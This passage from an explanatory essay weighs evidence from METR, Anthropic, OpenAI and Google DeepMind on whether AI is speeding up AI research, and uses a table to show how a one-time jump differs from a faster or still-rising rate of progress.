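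Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster.

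METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because setting them up took a day or two, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

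Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Even the full evidence would not settle the matter, since METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team was not unanimous. The public index scores alone are good evidence of some acceleration but weak evidence that the factor is two.

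Anthropic's own estimate also shows how uncertain the figure is. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for such acceleration.

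### From faster researchers to faster progress

A doubled pace would mean that researchers get much more than twice as much done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure. Capability depends on both training computation and better methods. If each used to contribute half of progress and computation keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts this at two to three times. Better methods need experiments as well as labour, so under the square-root rule above, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times.

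Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that AI now lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. In informal polls, the company's staff put the average at 12 times for their own work. The agreement between these figures should carry little weight, because staff answered by clicking emoji in a chat program. In May, METR (2026) had also judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such questions.

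OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect on labour. In October, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, double the share in March. If a researcher did only such tasks and the agents' share took no time, the researcher would be about 1.9 times as fast as without agents, compared with 1.3 times in March. For a tenfold speed-up, agents would have to complete 90% of the tasks. The real gain may be larger, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, or smaller, because somebody has to check their work.

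The average also hides large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The coding will hold up any project that needs both kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also tracks lines of code and numbers of experiments, but more code does not necessarily lead to better models, just as it has not led to a matching rise in software releases.

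Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later its new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that the laboratory was no longer at the frontier, so its chief had a reputation to repair. The October figures are stronger evidence than the interview, but an index based on a handful of models can take many months to show a change.

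We can't infer r from any of this evidence, because a company that suddenly gets much more research labour will speed up at first whether r is 0.7 or 3. To estimate r, we would need to see what happens later, when further acceleration has to come from the improvements AI has helped to make. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details outsiders would need to judge this for themselves.

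### A jump, a faster rate and a rate that keeps rising

Suppose a capability index has gained three points a quarter for years and now stands at 100. The table shows four ways it might continue.

| Months later | Old rate continues | One extra jump of six points | Rate doubles once | Rate keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | 109 | 106 | 104 |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 112 | 109 |
| 9 | 109 | 115 | 118 | 115 |
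| 12 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 122 |
| 15 | 115 | 121 | 130 | 130 |
| 18 | 118 | 124 | 136 | 139 |

After six months, the index stands at 112 whether it jumped or its rate of increase doubled. After 18 months, the two cases are 12 points apart because a jump leaves the old rate in place, so a forecaster who waits can tell them apart fairly easily. A rate that doubled once is much harder to distinguish from one that is still rising. Those two cases, shown in the last two columns, stay within three points of each other for a year and a half, and ordinary revisions to Epoch AI's index have been about that large. They would differ by 12 points only after two years.

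Anthropic's data provide a partial answer to the easier question. As Mowshowitz explains, the scores of its public models alone could be read as a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. One unusually large model could produce such a step. When unreleased models are included, a steeper slope fits the scores better than a step does, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The public saw something like a jump partly because some models were unreleased. A year of data is too little to show whether the rate is still rising.

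A trend from before AI contributed much to research provides a baseline for measuring any acceleration, because it shows how fast human researchers progressed with growing computing power. According to the conference site AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR treats a straight line on a logarithmic plot as a good default forecast because such lines have continued through large changes in scale. He accepts that slower growth in computing power could flatten the line and that AI improving its own software could steepen it. The earlier trend can't show how much steeper the line would get, since AI had done little of the research behind that trend.

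Plotting progress against research effort instead of time would help. While cumulative research grows at a steady rate, forecasts based on time and on effort agree, much as Moore's law and Wright's law usually do. But suppose r is 1.4 and cumulative research, which used to double every year, starts to double every six months because AI does much of it. A forecast based on time still predicts 1.4 doublings of software a year, while one based on effort predicts 2.8. An outsider making the second forecast would need to know how much useful research AI is doing and how fast algorithms are improving. Anthropic removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress from the published assessment.
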